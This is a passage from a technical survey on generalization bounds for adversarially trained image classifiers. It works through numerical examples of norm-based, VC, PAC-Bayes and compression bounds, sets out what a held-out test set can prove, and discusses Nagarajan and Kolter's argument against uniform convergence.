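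The correlation is also weak evidence about causes, because weight decay changes how well the network fits the training set, and the table above shows how strongly the gap follows that fit. For standard training, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. Many norm-based measures predicted generalization poorly, and some were larger for the networks that generalized better.

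von Berg, Fono and colleagues, in *The Price of Robustness* (2026), propose replacing weight norms with class stability, the expected distance from an input to the decision boundary. They prove a generalization bound that improves as this distance grows, and it applies even to discontinuous classifiers. But the expectation is over new inputs. If we already knew how far new inputs lie from the boundary, we would know most of what a robust generalization bound is supposed to tell us.

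### The bounds in numbers

Consider a fully connected ReLU network for CIFAR-10 with five layers of weights and 512 units in each hidden layer. Its weights have their usual initial values, which are random with variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit. The attack is ℓ2 with radius 0.5, and $n=50{,}000$. In its simplified form, the weight-covering bound of Xiao and colleagues is

$$\frac{(R+\varepsilon)\,m\sqrt{L\ln L}\,\prod_l M_l}{\sqrt n},$$

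leaving out numerical constants.

1. A typical image has norm 27.7, so $R+\varepsilon=28.2$.
2. The squared Frobenius norm of a layer is about twice its number of output units. This gives $M_l=32$ for the first four layers and 4.5 for the last, and a product of $4.7\times10^6$.
3. The width $m$ includes the input layer, so it is 3072, and $m\sqrt{L\ln L}$ is about 8,700.
4. Multiplying these together and dividing by $\sqrt{50{,}000}\approx224$ gives about $5\times10^9$.

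The full theorem gives a slightly smaller result, $1.5\times10^9$, because it uses the actual number of weights, 2.4 million. Restoring the constants for ten classes and a margin of γ = 1 raises the bound on the gap to about $1.4\times10^{11}$. That margin is generous, since the initial scores are typically below 1.

Training cannot produce a margin larger than $\sqrt2\,R\prod_lM_l$. Substituting this limit into the bound cancels the norms, but the bound is still about 780. Even with the largest possible margin, bringing the bound below 1 would take 30 billion images.

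The other bounds for deep networks give smaller but equally useless numbers. The table shows their complexity terms for the same network with γ = 1, without numerical constants. The last three rows also omit some or all of the logarithms.

| Bound | Complexity term |
|---|---|
| Weight cover, Frobenius norms (Xiao and colleagues) | $1.5\times10^9$ |
| Weight cover, spectral norms | $2\times10^4$ |
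| Cover of the perturbation set (Mustafa and colleagues) | $6\times10^7$ |
| Tree transform (Khim and Loh) | $4\times10^5$ |
| Cover by random sampling (Xiao and Sun) | $5\times10^5$ |
| PAC-Bayes (Xiao, Sun and Luo) | $2\times10^5$ |

The missing constants could change the order of the lower rows, but they could not make any of the bounds informative because they are mostly well above 1. Changing from Frobenius to spectral norms reduces the first bound 65,000-fold, so much of its size comes from the proof rather than the network or the attack.

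No proof technique can make a bound informative if it covers all networks of this size without limiting their weights. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that standard networks can fit CIFAR-10 training images with random labels. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, found that networks can fit random labels even under adversarial attack, although some training methods fail to converge. If a class of networks can robustly fit every labelling, its adversarial Rademacher complexity is ½ and the bound on the generalization gap is at least 1.

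We can also use the Rademacher theorem to derive a lower bound on complexity from a robust gap, as *Does Order Matter* does. The adversarially trained VGG-19 network of Xiao and colleagues had a gap of 0.589. With a confidence term of 0.018, any class that contains this network must have a complexity of at least about 0.28, unless the training sample was very unusual or PGD missed many successful attacks on the training images. A correct bound on this gap must be at least 0.589, and a bound of 1 is vacuous, so the two differ by a factor of at most 1.7.

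VC theory fails for a simpler reason, which is that the networks have many more weights than training images. The five-layer network has 47 weights per training image, and ResNet-18 has 234. The leave-one-out bound for majority votes, $60V/(n+1)$, is below 1 only if $V$ is at most 833. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues proved that some deep ReLU networks with $W$ weights and $L$ layers have a VC dimension of order $WL\log(W/L)$, which contradicts the claim by Xiao and colleagues that a network's VC dimension is at most its number of parameters.

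### What a test set can prove

We can bound a network's robust loss using a held-out test set, without any of these calculations. With 10,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality from the first section gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points, provided we can compute the robust loss exactly. This margin does not depend on the number of weights, the training method or the norms. Many robustness evaluations use fewer images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, uses robust accuracies for ImageNet models measured on 1,000 validation images, which gives a margin of 3.9 points.

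The guarantee requires that the test images play no part in choosing the network. Early stopping often breaks this rule, but the resulting error is easy to bound. Using the same 10,000 images to choose the best of 200 saved versions raises the margin of error from 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points, because the bound must hold for all 200 versions at once.

The harder condition to meet is computing the robust loss exactly. An attack can prove that a network fails on an image, but not that it is robust there. In *PRBench*, one ResNet-18 trained on the worst of several random perturbations had 33.5% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack. For the ResNet-18 trained with PGD, AutoAttack found errors on 53.7% of the test images. The network's robust risk is therefore at least 52.4% with 95% confidence, but this test gives no upper limit.

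Certificates give an upper limit on the robust error, but for networks with ordinary adversarial training, this limit can be far above the error under attack, or even 100%, as in the MNIST experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues. A generalization theorem would not help, because its training term also contains the exact robust loss. The training error under PGD can underestimate that loss, so adding even a perfect bound on the generalization gap could give a number below the true robust risk.

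A test set measures a trained network's risk but does not explain why that risk is high or low. The case for generalization bounds is therefore that they might explain it, and researchers disagree about whether uniform convergence can.

### The argument of Nagarajan and Kolter

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued against uniform convergence as an explanation in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They first observed that several norm-based bounds grew as they trained on more MNIST images, even though test error fell. The bounds grew because the norms increased faster than $1/\sqrt n$ decreased, where $n$ is the number of training images.

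Nagarajan and Kolter's main argument doesn't depend on any particular norm. They consider the smallest possible uniform-convergence bound for a given training algorithm and distribution, which requires uniform convergence only on typical samples and only over the classifiers that the algorithm is likely to produce. They construct problems in which even this bound is close to 1 while the actual test error is close to 0.

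In a small version of their linear example, each input has one signal coordinate, equal to 0.2 for label + and −0.2 for label −, and 100,000 coordinates of Gaussian noise whose length is about 3. The learner multiplies each of 100 training examples by its label and adds them up to get a weight vector $w$ of length about 36. The signal contributes $100\times0.2^2=4$ to every margin. A training example's own noise adds another 9 to its margin because that noise is part of $w$. The noise in a new example adds almost nothing.

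Reversing the noise in every training example, while leaving the signal and labels alone, produces a sample exactly as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. But the noise now contributes −9, so $w$ misclassifies every example in the reversed sample. A uniform-convergence bound that holds with probability above ½ must cover some sample together with its reversal. It must therefore allow for a difference of 1 between the error of $w$ on a typical sample and the risk of $w$, which is practically 0.

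They found the same behaviour in a neural network trained to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. Moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label produces a sample with the same distribution as the training data. The network misclassified this sample, although it classified fresh points accurately.

### Does the argument apply to the robust loss?

In the linear example, an ℓ2 attack of radius ε subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ from each margin. The vector $w$ points nearly in the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin, so adversarial training would move towards the same classifier.

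| Example | Margin, no attack | Margin, ε = 0.05 | Margin, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 13 | 11.2 | 7.6 |
| New | 4 | 2.2 | −1.4 |
| Training, noise reversed | −5 | −6.8 | −10.4 |

At ε = 0.05, the argument carries over unchanged. The robust risk and the robust training error are both practically 0, but the robust error on the reversed sample is 1, since an attack can't correct a mistake. At ε = 0.15, the classifier is still perfect on the training set under attack and on new data without one, but it fails on all new data under attack because the attacker can exploit the noise that $w$ memorised. The robust gap is therefore 1, so a bound of 1 is correct. A robust classifier still exists at this ε, because one that uses only the signal coordinate tolerates any attack below 0.2.

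Most fully trained networks resemble the second case more than the first. When the measured gap is 50 points, a large bound partly reflects how poorly the network generalizes. Nagarajan and Kolter's objection matters more for networks with small robust gaps, such as the ResNet-18 trained with ALP.

One reply to the original argument is that the reversed sample is a harmless failure, since the classifier does worse on that sample than on new data, and a guarantee only has to rule out the opposite. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) make this precise for noisy linear regression in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*. They agree that bounding the difference between training and test error for every predictor in a set cannot explain why the smallest-norm solution learns, but it is enough to consider only low-norm predictors that fit the sample perfectly. This restriction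 removes the problem in the linear example, because $w$ does not fit the reversed sample.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) compares the trained classifier with a surrogate that fits the data slightly less well but has similar risk. The surrogate belongs to a class where uniform convergence works. *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm Interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020) strengthens the objection by showing that, for some regression problems, any bound that meets a mild condition and depends only on the trained model, the sample size and the confidence level must sometimes be very loose.

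The reply of Zhou and colleagues transfers poorly to adversarial training because it requires a perfect fit. The VGG-19 network achieved one, with a robust training error of 0.02%, but its robust gap is huge, so there is no good generalization to explain. The network trained with ALP has a small gap but fails on 37.5% of its training images under attack. The surrogate approach looks more promising for such networks because it does not require a perfect fit, but someone would still have to construct a suitable surrogate for the robust loss.

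### Testing the assumptions

The table compares what each family of bounds assumes.

| Family | Exact worst attack | Fixed before training | Layers | Independent examples | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear analysis | a formula gives it | weight norm and γ | one linear layer | yes | ℓr ball |
| Semidefinite relaxation | not needed, uses an upper limit | four norm limits and γ | one hidden ReLU layer | yes | ℓ∞ ball |
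| Tree transform | not needed, uses an upper limit | norm limits for each layer and γ | fully connected, increasing activations | yes | ℓr ball |
| Covering numbers | needed on the training set | norm limits for each layer and γ | fully connected | yes | any bounded set in some versions |
| VC theory | needed, together with exact robust ERM | the class, with $V$ well below $n$ | any | yes | any known perturbation sets |
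| PAC-Bayes | needed, except in bounds for one attack algorithm or random perturbations | the prior | fully connected or simple residual | yes, and independent of the prior | ball, attack algorithm or random perturbations |
| Stability | needed for the sharper bounds | step sizes and smoothness constants | smooth in the weights | yes, with random picks by SGD | ball of known radius |

Some of these conditions are easy to relax. We can use the norms of the trained network if we prove the bound for every combination in a grid of values, as in the first section. With 100 possible values for γ and for each of the five norms in the network above, in steps of 10%, there are $10^{12}$ combinations. Proving the bound for all of them at once raises the confidence term from 0.018 to only 0.053. Rounding every value to the next step increases the complexity term by a factor of at most 1.8. Both increases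 are negligible compared with a bound of $10^{11}$.

The restriction on layers is more serious. ResNet-18 has skip connections and usually batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input using averages over a batch of examples. Multiplying the weights just before such a step by ten leaves the trained function essentially unchanged but multiplies the norm product by ten, so one must merge the normalisation into the weights before applying a norm-based bound. During training, batch normalisation also makes an example's output depend on the other examples in its batch, which conflicts with the definition of the robust loss. For transformers, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that when inputs are unbounded, there is no finite limit on how fast a standard attention layer's output can change. A bound can still use the limited size of real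 inputs, but the product of layer norms no longer describes the network.

The theorem can still apply when the training images are randomly flipped and cropped, because we can treat these random changes as part of the loss, so that $n$ remains the number of original images. The theorem then bounds the robust risk on randomly cropped images, which may differ slightly from the risk on the uncropped test images.

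Generated images are harder to reconcile with the theorem's assumptions. If 30% of the training examples are real and the theorem applies to the mixture, the robust risk on real images could be as large as the risk on the mixture divided by 0.3. Even a good bound of 0.25 for the mixture therefore gives a bound of only 0.83 for real images. Independence also fails if the generator learned from the same 50,000 training images, because the generated examples then depend on the real ones.

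The CIFAR-10 test set is not perfectly independent of the training set, since 3.3% of its images have near-duplicates there, as *Do We Train on Test Data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2020) reports. A guarantee for one distribution, whether it comes from theory or a held-out test set, also does not extend to a slightly different one. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports that ordinary accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on new CIFAR-10 test images collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible.

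The last column of the table matters once a network is deployed, because the theorem does not cover an attacker who rotates the image or uses a slightly larger radius. This limit cannot explain why the bounds are loose on benchmarks, though, where the experimenter chooses the attack.

### The ImageNet bound of 2026

*Upper Bounds on the Generalization Error of Deep Learning Models* (Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the view that bounds give little information about trained deep networks. It reports bounds that are consistently non-vacuous for robust networks trained on ImageNet, and closer to the measured errors than those of existing methods. What these bounds prove depends on which of two meanings "robust" has.

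The result belongs to a line of work that Xu and Mannor began in *Robustness and Generalization* (2012). Divide the space of labelled inputs into $K$ cells. Let $v$ be the largest amount by which the loss can differ between a training example and any other example in the same cell. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+v+\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

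Robustness in this theorem means that $v$ is small, so the loss is nearly constant within each cell. The theorem includes no attacker, and $R$ is the ordinary risk.

With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and 1,000 cells, the last term is only about 0.03. The difficulty is $v$, which equals 1 under the zero-one loss if even one cell contains both a correctly classified training image and a possible input that the network misclassifies. *Gentle robustness implies Generalization* (2024) shows that earlier bounds of this type can be vacuous even for the Bayes optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error. Nuhu and colleagues scale the robustness term by the numbers of stable and unstable samples in each region, so that a few bad regions no longer determine the whole bound.

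Their bound limits the "true error" under the zero-one loss, so it is almost certainly a bound on clean error, evaluated on networks that happen to be robust. Such a bound implies nothing about performance under attack. For example, after standard training, the VGG-19 network of Xiao and colleagues had a clean test error of 10.45% and a robust error of 100%.

Non-vacuous bounds on clean error are no longer rare. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues obtained one in 2019 by compressing an ImageNet network, and *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) seeks tight bounds from the quality of a network's representations. Some of these arguments also apply formally to the robust loss. Xu and Mannor's theorem still holds when the robust loss replaces the loss, but $v$ must then account for every attack on every possible input in a cell.

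Compression shows how little room adversarial training leaves. If a code chosen before training describes the network in $k$ bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)-\hat R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{k\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 50,000 training images, this is below 1 only if $k$ is less than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. For the adversarially trained VGG-19 network, the measured gap of 0.589 implies that $k$ is at least about 50,000 bits, or one bit per training image, with the same exceptions as for the complexity estimate above. A useful compression bound for that network would need a code between these two lengths. Since the network has about 20 million weights, the code would have to use less than a hundredth of a bit per weight.
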